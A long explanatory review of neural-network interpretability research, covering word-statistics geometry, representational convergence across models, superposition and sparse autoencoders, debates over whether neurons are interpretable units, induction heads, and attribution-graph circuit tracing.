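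The evidence from the sky is weaker than it appears in the table. If the similarity of two objects inside a model depends only on the angle between them, these patterns follow mathematically, whatever caused the similarity. Linking the patterns to text requires word counts, but co-occurrence had almost no relation to position in the sky in the 17-million-token Wikipedia sample. Storan and colleagues found a significant relation in only 4 of 24 astronomy books, and embeddings made from those four matched the sphere with a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 by chance. They calculate that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind could produce a match as good as the model's, and think it plausible that the model was trained on that much. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that the sphere became weak when their prompts were about anything other than nearness in the sky.

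### Do the data alone fix the representation?

If word statistics determined the geometry completely, different models trained on similar data should end up with the same representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are converging, even when some learn from text and others from images. Its measure of similarity takes each item's nearest neighbours in one model and counts how many are also its nearest neighbours in another. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks were more alike. Better language models were also more similar to vision models when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures.

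Huh and colleagues use pointwise mutual information, the same quantity that produces the circle, to derive a geometry that different models might converge on. They consider models that learn to tell observations that occur together from random pairs. Under idealised conditions, the inner product of two observations' best representations equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. If pictures and text both recorded the same events completely, they would have the same co-occurrence statistics and so lead to the same geometry. Colours fit this idea, since co-occurrence counts from images arrange them in roughly the same way as models trained on text, and the arrangement resembles human perception. But real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and the highest agreement between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of 1.

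In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Some similarity scores are higher for wider networks even when the representations are unrelated. Reporting the best match between any two layers also raises the scores of deeper networks, because they have more pairs of layers to compare. To correct for both effects, they shuffled which caption belonged to which picture and compared the real scores with the shuffled ones.

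Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction reduced the correlation between the language model's ability and linear CKA, a common measure of overall geometry, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis: models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

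*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest network of links that joins all the items in each model, then counts the links the models share. This measure showed the same convergence as nearest neighbours. When shared links counted for less the more their lengths differed between models, both scores fell and the trend with model size flattened. Models thus seem to converge much more on which items are related, near and far, than on exact geometry.

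There is also a mathematical reason why the data alone can't guarantee a round circle, even if the months' circular order comes from the text. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that, for models trained on prediction with a linear output layer, theory determines the representations only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch a circle into an ellipse, although a linear probe could still recover every position. Standard word2vec, which gives each word one vector as a word and another as context, has the same freedom. The shape therefore depends on the starting weights, as it did in the two-weight network, so Karkada and colleagues had to assume particular starting weights.

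### Concepts without a symmetry

The proofs apply to word embeddings, which learn from pairs of words and give each word a single vector. A language model instead adjusts its representation of a word to the context. In Gemma 2, "May" stays off the circle in every layer when it appears alone, but after "The month of the year is" it moves towards its place on the circle in later layers. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of this adjustment. Their derivation also gives the final shape of a representation but not when it appears during a language model's training.

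The larger gap is that the theory does not explain concepts that have no cycle, line or map behind them. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words will lack the required symmetry, and that they chose months, chords and stars because these have it. Nobody has proposed a group of moves that would turn "justice" into "irony" and leave word counts unchanged. Other regularities in text can explain some cases. For example, a related theory uses yes-or-no attributes, instead of positions on a line, to explain why word vectors complete analogies such as king and queen. But according to Karkada and colleagues, the geometry of hierarchies, such as animals, mammals and dogs, remains unexplained. Even for the months, the researchers chose the twelve words before calculating their shape, so the theory does not predict which groups of words a model will treat as a concept.

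## Superposition, and whether the features found in networks are unique

To learn which concepts a network has formed without choosing them in advance, researchers have to break its activations into meaningful parts. Many single neurons are poor candidates for these parts because they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular. If that is right, researchers have to separate the features before studying them, and there may be more than one way to do so.

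### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in a network small enough to follow by hand. Its input $x$ is a list of features, most of them zero at any time. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into a smaller hidden layer $h$, and the same weights then expand it again:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

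Training adjusts $W$ and the constants $b$ so that the output $y$ copies the input, and errors on important features count more. Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the hidden layer stores one feature.

Two hidden dimensions have room for at most two mutually perpendicular directions. When each of five features was active in only 10 percent of inputs, the network still stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by about −0.81.

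Suppose that each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), the corners are numbered in order, every direction has a length of 1.20, and every constant in $b$ is −0.45. If only feature 1 is present, its output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its two neighbours get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the other two get negative totals, which ReLU turns into 0, so the copy is perfect. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, both of their outputs are 0, and feature 2, which is absent, gets 0.45.

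Sparsity makes this tolerable because it makes such collisions rare. If each feature is present independently 10 percent of the time, two or more coincide in about 8 percent of inputs. If each is present 1 percent of the time, they coincide in about 0.1 percent.

Elhage and colleagues found that the network's arrangement of features depended on how sparse they were. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was active 20 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. A rough calculation reproduces this order. It assumes that all features matter equally, that the weights are simple and chosen by hand, and that the output for a dropped feature is always its average value. The table gives the expected squared error, summed over the five features.

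| How often each feature is present | Two stored at right angles | Four stored in opposite pairs | Five stored in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

All three errors change smoothly with sparsity, but the number of features that gives the lowest error switches from two to four at 33 percent, and from four to five at about 13 percent. A slight change in the data can therefore change which features the best network stores. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. It occurs between networks trained on different data, so it does not by itself explain a jump within a single training run. However, they also observed sudden jumps during training, which they compare to energy levels in physics.

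*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network with equally important features. Depending on the data and the width of the hidden layer, the best solution stores all the features, only some of them but more than the layer has dimensions, or no more than the layer has dimensions. If the features are also equally frequent, the data doesn't determine which ones the network drops, so the choice must come from the starting weights.

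Two dimensions leave unusually little room for features. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A wide layer could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with little interference. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute absolute values on features in superposition. They suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones, an idea that researchers have since used to derive scaling laws. But each input to the toy network is already a single feature, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

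### Undoing the overlap

If activations are sums of overlapping directions, a second network might be able to recover the parts. Sparse autoencoders attempt this. They build on decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying them to models with billions of parameters. An autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of strengths $f$, then rebuilds the vector from them:

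$$f = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W^{\text{dec}}f + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the strengths from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. A common version of the training objective is

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

with every direction held at length 1. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries, and a larger $\lambda$ buys more sparsity at the price of accuracy. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is active, or have a language model read them, and give the entry a name.

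The objective rewards a short and accurate description of the activations. If more than one such description exists, optimizing the objective may not recover the features that the network uses.

### When a decomposition is unique

In the pentagon, there can be more than one way to read the active features from the hidden layer, even when their directions are known. Adding the directions of features 1 and 3 gives a vector in the direction of feature 2, with 0.62 times its length. Someone who sees only the hidden layer cannot tell whether features 1 and 3 are both present or feature 2 is weakly present. The sparsity penalty favours the second explanation even when the first is true.

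Two different lists of feature strengths cannot give the same activation if no input activates more than $k$ features and no direction in any set of $2k$ is a weighted sum of the others. If they did, subtracting one list from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero, so one of those directions would be a weighted sum of the others. The pentagon meets the condition for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$, because any four directions in a plane include one that is a weighted sum of the others.

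An autoencoder must also find the directions, which is harder. Even in the best case, the data can determine them only up to order, sign and scale. Dhor and Chen (2026) say in *Intrinsic Structure* that autoencoder features are identified "in practice not at all".

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which training favours the less natural description. A network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one of each. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while one with nine can have an entry for every combination. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. If the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the sum of strengths is 2 for the smaller dictionary and about 1.41, the diagonal of a unit square, for the larger one. Training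 a dictionary with room for nine entries therefore favours "blue square" over separate entries for "blue" and "square".

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Leask and colleagues looked for this in eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They copied entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. When they moved entries from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768, those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every existing entry usually improved the reconstruction, because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed. More similar entries usually made the reconstruction worse, because they added the same information a second time.

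Those similar entries were often narrower versions of the old ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, split into three in a larger dictionary, with one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. But Leask and colleagues also found entries that each resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, as an entry for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

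Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary to take such combinations apart. It broke an entry for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries thus contain information that smaller ones miss, but also some entries that can be broken down further. Leask and colleagues do not know whether a single definitive list of features exists, but they conclude that just making dictionaries larger is unlikely to produce one. They recommend choosing a size that suits the task.

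The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random seed. Dhor and Chen cite several studies in which autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds found materially different features. They argue that better tuning will not fix this, because the training objective covers one layer's activations in isolation, with no term for the computation that produced them or for the layers that use them.

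Dhor and Chen therefore looked for a property that does not depend on such choices. They treated successive layers as moments in time and fitted a matrix that maps a set of measurements at each layer to those at the next. Under their assumptions, the matrix's eigenvalues do not depend on the coordinates used, and the error in estimating them shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, which is an exponent of −0.5. In Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model, the fitted exponent was −0.506.

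However, the patterns that go with these eigenvalues were less meaningful. On a standard test involving indirect objects, they predicted the effects of switching off parts of the network less well than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The method also classed two copies of one architecture, trained with different random seeds, as distinct. Dhor and Chen conclude that what the data can identify is not the same as what a person can interpret. The theory of hidden directions had a similar gap, since a target determined a subspace but not which directions inside it were the concepts.

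### What a high score establishes

In practice, researchers rarely need the whole dictionary. They look for the entries behind one behaviour, usually by scoring how closely each entry's activity correlates with that behaviour across many prompts. Then they strengthen or delete the top-scoring entries to change the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that an entry's score does not in general predict how strengthening or deleting it will affect the behaviour.

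In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Deleting the entry with the 23rd-highest score raised this probability to 0.403. Deleting the highest-scoring entry hardly changed it, although doing so moved the activations four times as far.

The reason is that prompts show how a model responds only to the activations they produce. Suppose every observed activation has the form $(a, 0)$, and the output always equals $a$. The rule inside the model could be $a$ or $a + 100b$, where $b$ is the second coordinate. Both fit every observation, but raising $b$ by 1 has no effect under the first rule and raises the output by 100 under the second. Guo and colleagues prove that no score calculated from observed activations and outputs alone can determine the effect of such a change, unless researchers can rule out the alternative responses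 on other grounds.

The model's gradients supply the missing information, since they measure how the output responds to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues compared gradients with a linear probe in four pairings of a language model with an autoencoder. When deleting a single entry changed the output, gradients correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe. One reason a probe can fail is that it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when the deleted entry was active only earlier in the text.

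An entry that passes this stricter test has a real effect on the model, but there may be other good descriptions of the cause. For example, pushing activations along "blue square" would change whatever the network computes from colour and shape, and pushing along "blue" and "square" together would have exactly the same effect.

### What counts as a feature

Part of the difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on what an autoencoder should find. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. They also considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include "cat plus car" as readily as "cat". Restricting the term to properties that people understand would exclude, for example, any chemical structure that the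 protein-folding model AlphaFold might learn before chemists discover it.

Leask and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the ideal units are unique, leave nothing out and cannot be broken down further. Such a unit can still have more than one dimension, like the circle of months described by Engels and colleagues, and a dictionary of single directions will use several entries to cover it. Many studies simply treat whatever entries an autoencoder produces as the features. A network's features then change with the autoencoder's size and random seed.

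### The case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that most of this untangling is unnecessary. Cammarata had helped find one of the examples that convinced the field of superposition. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, reinterprets those examples and proposes that a network's own neurons are its natural units.

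The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata's new analysis, it detects a V shape found in both. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese technology press report on the essay, adds that a fox's pointed face and a fireboat's jets of water activate the same neuron, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata also re-examined a car feature that had seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons for later layers to use, and found no later neuron that uses that combination. Leiphone reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera.

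Cammarata also improved the network's architecture. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With the new architecture and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained easy to interpret. Smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

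Leiphone describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata reduced a layer of 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons covered a wider but coherent range, and one replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, whereas superposition would predict neurons that each respond to a jumble of unrelated features. This result is evidence against superposition only if the features were sparse enough, because the toy model also predicts that a narrow layer will not pack unrelated features together when they are dense.

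The essay's evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI classed only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff for counting weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

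The essay proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's inputs look unrelated if you examine it only at the end of training.

A related way to understand such neurons is to look at their effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps produce the name "John" for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a readable neuron may still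 be only a small part of an explanation.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, tested how many neurons matter at once in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero raised the loss by just 2.9 percent. AI agents also described each neuron, and another model used these descriptions to tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Text on a related subject would have been a harder test than random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

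inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9 percent fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the larger model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The figure for Goodfire's model also looks less impressive once it includes the expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Their rule then keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, not 7.8 percent.

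These counts measure how much there is to read for each token, not whether each neuron has one meaning. Even if every neuron had one meaning, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. All 286,000 neurons add their outputs to a vector with only a few thousand entries, so their directions have to overlap.

Other researchers doubted that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that researchers do not yet know how much combinations of neurons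 matter. The answer affects how much the approach can explain, because a circle of months or days is a pattern across many neurons, and a list of what each neuron does separately could miss it.

Leiphone also reports that in Cammarata's comparison, autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the neurons they were meant to untangle. Since features become narrower as a dictionary grows, that result probably depends on the dictionary's size, which an observer has to choose. Neurons avoid this problem because the architecture fixes their number. But if a neuron for cars divides into neurons for kinds of car as the network grows, the definition Elhage and colleagues preferred gives no final list of features either, because a still larger network would divide them further.

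Choosing neurons as the unit of analysis would also not explain why training produced these particular neurons. Recursive generalization describes a neuron's growth only after someone has observed it. Nobody can yet calculate from the training text that a detector for "iy" will extend to "do it yourself" rather than to something else. An autoencoder's dictionary explains even less, because it is learned only from the trained network's activations, and another dictionary may describe them just as well.

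## Induction heads and the limits of explaining a model by its circuits

A list of features, whether neurons or dictionary entries, does not show how a model combines them to produce an output. Barez and colleagues present circuits as the way to fill this gap, because a circuit describes which components affect which others. The best-studied circuit in language models is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated text. Researchers know how it works, have tracked how it forms in dozens of models, and have partly derived why it forms.

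### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

The text "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt" has five tokens: "Aunt", "Sally", "waved", the full stop and the second "Aunt". A model can predict that "Sally" comes next by copying the token that followed the first "Aunt", without knowing anything about Aunt Sally.

An attention head computes three vectors at every position, called the query, the key and the value. The weight that position $i$ places on position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$. Apart from a constant scaling, it is

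$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the residual stream at position $i$. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The vector at "Sally" now includes the information that "Aunt" came just before.
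2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches the keys of tokens that came just after an "Aunt". Only "Sally" did.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Sally" to the last position, which raises the probability of "Sally" as the next token.

If the match has a score of 6 and the other four positions have scores of 0, "Sally" gets 99 percent of the attention. In a text of 500 tokens, the same match gets only 45 percent, because the small contributions of the other 499 positions add up.

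The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time and increase that token's predicted probability. A standard transformer with one layer cannot have such a head, because the key at "Sally" would contain no information about the preceding "Aunt".

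### A brief window in training

In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions from earlier text in the same input. Olsson and colleagues measured it in 34 transformers as the average loss on the 50th token minus the average loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed nearly constant. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was only 1 to 2 percent of training, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. The timing varies, since the Pythia models in Howe's study made a similar jump between about 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens.

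The models' predictions changed where copying should affect them. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Timing alone can't show that the heads caused the gain. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

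$$k_j' = \beta\,k_j + (1-\beta)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\beta$ between 0 and 1. This change makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In small trained models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. Another change in the same window, such as the models becoming able to combine layers, could have caused both the heads and the gain. New mechanisms may also have formed later without changing the score. The loss on the 50th token keeps falling during training, so it probably takes a better model to hold the loss on later tokens 0.4 below it.

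*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) gives a cleaner result on a small artificial task, in which a transformer had to choose the correct one of two labels in its input. The network first learned to guess between the two, and its loss then suddenly dropped to almost zero as induction circuits formed. Cutting the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 percent. The first layer's heads therefore mattered almost entirely through their effect on the second layer, as the two-step mechanism requires.

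### Theories of how the two heads form

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) proves that three gradient steps can produce the circuit in a simplified transformer. The first step trains the later head's output weights, the second trains its keys, and the third trains the earlier head's keys. The proof shows that the gradients lead towards the circuit, but it assumes this order. When Howe trained all the weights together, the previous-token head formed first in every run.

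*Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) proves that training converges to a more general version of the circuit. Its data come from a Markov chain, in which the next token's probabilities depend on a limited number of earlier tokens. The proof assumes that different parts of the network are trained in three separate stages. It also assumes that the starting weights differ slightly between heads, so that each head can specialise in a different relevant earlier position.

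*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to predicting when the circuit forms. It proves that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, 19 numbers are enough to describe the whole path of training. In the experiments, only three of these numbers mattered for the formation of the induction head. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples it.

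All three theories use artificial data designed so that earlier tokens help with prediction. They explain how gradient descent can find the circuit when the data make it useful, but none provides a way to calculate the figure of 2.5 billion tokens from the statistics of ordinary text.

### Abilities that arrive at random times

A formula for the time would also have to account for the random seed, which affected when the Pythia models learned to repeat a sequence and whether some of the small ones learned it at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani and colleagues, June 2026) reports this result from ten training runs each of models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 public copies of the weights, saved during training. The researchers tested each ability with a single prompt and looked for the first copy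 that predicted the next token correctly.

One prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then started again, stopping at 8. All ten versions of the two largest models learned to continue with 9. Seed and size had similar effects on completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in a sentence about Mary and John. Even at about the size of GPT-2 Small, models trained from most seeds often failed to learn to choose the right name.

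Baherwani and colleagues also plotted the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. It stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, so the jump was not just a product of their all-or-nothing criterion. However, the copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so the change may have taken hundreds of steps.

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the last copy that failed with the first that succeeded. They ran both on the same prompt and copied one head's attention pattern, the full table of weights $\alpha_{ij}$, from the later model into the earlier one, leaving everything else unchanged. After trying each head, they patched in the 16 patterns that had raised the correct token's probability most. This restored most of the gain, while patching fewer heads restored less. In the number task, two of these heads attended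 almost equally to every token in the earlier model but showed the previous-token and copying patterns of an induction circuit in the later one.

The experiment shows that the failing copies already had most of what they needed apart from these attention patterns. It is weaker evidence about which heads matter in general, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. To check how much the choice depended on the prompt, they compared the top 16 heads for different prompts of the number task in seven of the largest models. On average, the heads shared by two prompts made up 23 percent of all the heads chosen for either, compared with 5 percent by chance. In one model the overlap was barely above chance. The models also succeeded on different prompts at different times, so the time at which a model learned to repeat also depends on the prompt.

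### What makes an attention pattern hard to learn

Nobody knows in advance the right attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues designed two tasks in which they did know it. In the first, the input is a row of random bits (zeros and ones). Each bit of the answer is 1 if a fixed set of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. If the set has two or more bits, no single input bit is correlated with the answer. The same difficulty made the task with two signs impossible for a linear network.

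The loss of a one-layer transformer fell in steps when each bit of the answer depended on three of 16 input bits. At one of these steps, two heads together switched from attending almost uniformly to attending to the three inputs relevant to one bit of the answer. Networks with different seeds learned the bits of the answer in different orders.

| Input bits | Possible sets containing half the bits | What the models learned in 10,000 steps |
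|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | Sets of every size |
| 16 | 12,870 | Small and large sets, with most difficulty near half |
| 32 | About 601 million | Almost nothing except sets of one bit or all 32 |

The hardest sets contained about half of the bits, and there are more sets of that size than of any other. This would make sense if training searches among many candidate attention patterns, but Baherwani and colleagues did not derive the difficulty from the number of candidates. They did show that the attention pattern was the obstacle. With 16 bits and sets of eight, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when they added a bonus to the attention scores at the right positions.

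In the second task, a row of coloured cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The model must infer from earlier steps which of up to 256 rules applies. The right attention pattern is always the same small window, but it became harder to find as the row grew. When Baherwani and colleagues lengthened the row from 4 to 256 cells, the smooth fall in the loss became a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. The attention bonus shortened the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. Changing the number of rules usually made little difference.

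These experiments suggest why larger models acquire abilities earlier. Adding attention heads improved learning on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately for a useful pattern. But larger Pythia models also tend to have more layers, and extra layers made the first task harder. An architecture that replaces attention with fixed, learned connections between positions learned the first task about ten times as fast, but did worse on the second. So how hard a pattern is to learn depends on the architecture as well as the data. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that their artificial patterns depend on position, whereas an induction head's pattern depends on which tokens appear, so induction heads may behave differently.

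### Attribution graphs in large models

Researchers usually study circuits in larger models one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map the steps between a prompt and the next token. The method first trains a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to approximate what the feed-forward layers compute rather than just reconstruct their activations. Each of its features can contribute to several layers. When the transcoder replaced the feed-forward layers in an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same for about half of the test prompts.

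To study one prompt, the researchers keep the attention patterns that the original model computed and add error terms to make up for the transcoder's mistakes. The resulting copy matches the original model's output on that prompt exactly. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and the prompt's tokens, and feature $s$ contributes

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

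to feature $t$. Here $a_s$ is the activity of feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total strength of the direct routes between the two. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.3 therefore adds 0.6. Software then removes the features and connections that matter least, which cuts the number of features about tenfold and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and people group related features by hand.

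*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

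Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as selected successes, each covering only a small part of what the model does. The method sometimes fails because it takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues tried a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph connected the earlier "Sally" directly to the predicted "Sally" but didn't show why the model attended to the earlier one, which is what an induction circuit explains.

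Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features. Tassis and Crovella (2026) trace the causes of a head's attention from a single run of the model, without a transcoder or patching. But several other successors from 2026 still hold attention fixed:

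- *ADAG* (2026) builds the graphs from neurons and automates the grouping and naming that people had done by hand.
- *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the origins of a concept that a linear probe finds in the activations.
- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also takes images, and relies on human experts to identify the final circuit.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the original algorithm and limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features.

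### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

More than one circuit may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks trained on logic functions, using networks small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for the same problem in language models, starting from an example in Goodfire's essay on interpretable neurons. The example is a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Removing 18 selected neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to "Simba", the film's main character, but removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models and chose 12 neurons for each question. Replacing these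 neurons' activity with their activity when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character?") made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activity of random neurons never did.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In the 28 cases, between one and eight neurons were enough to change the model's preferred answer. In 17 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident, though Yavuz noticed this only after seeing some of the results.

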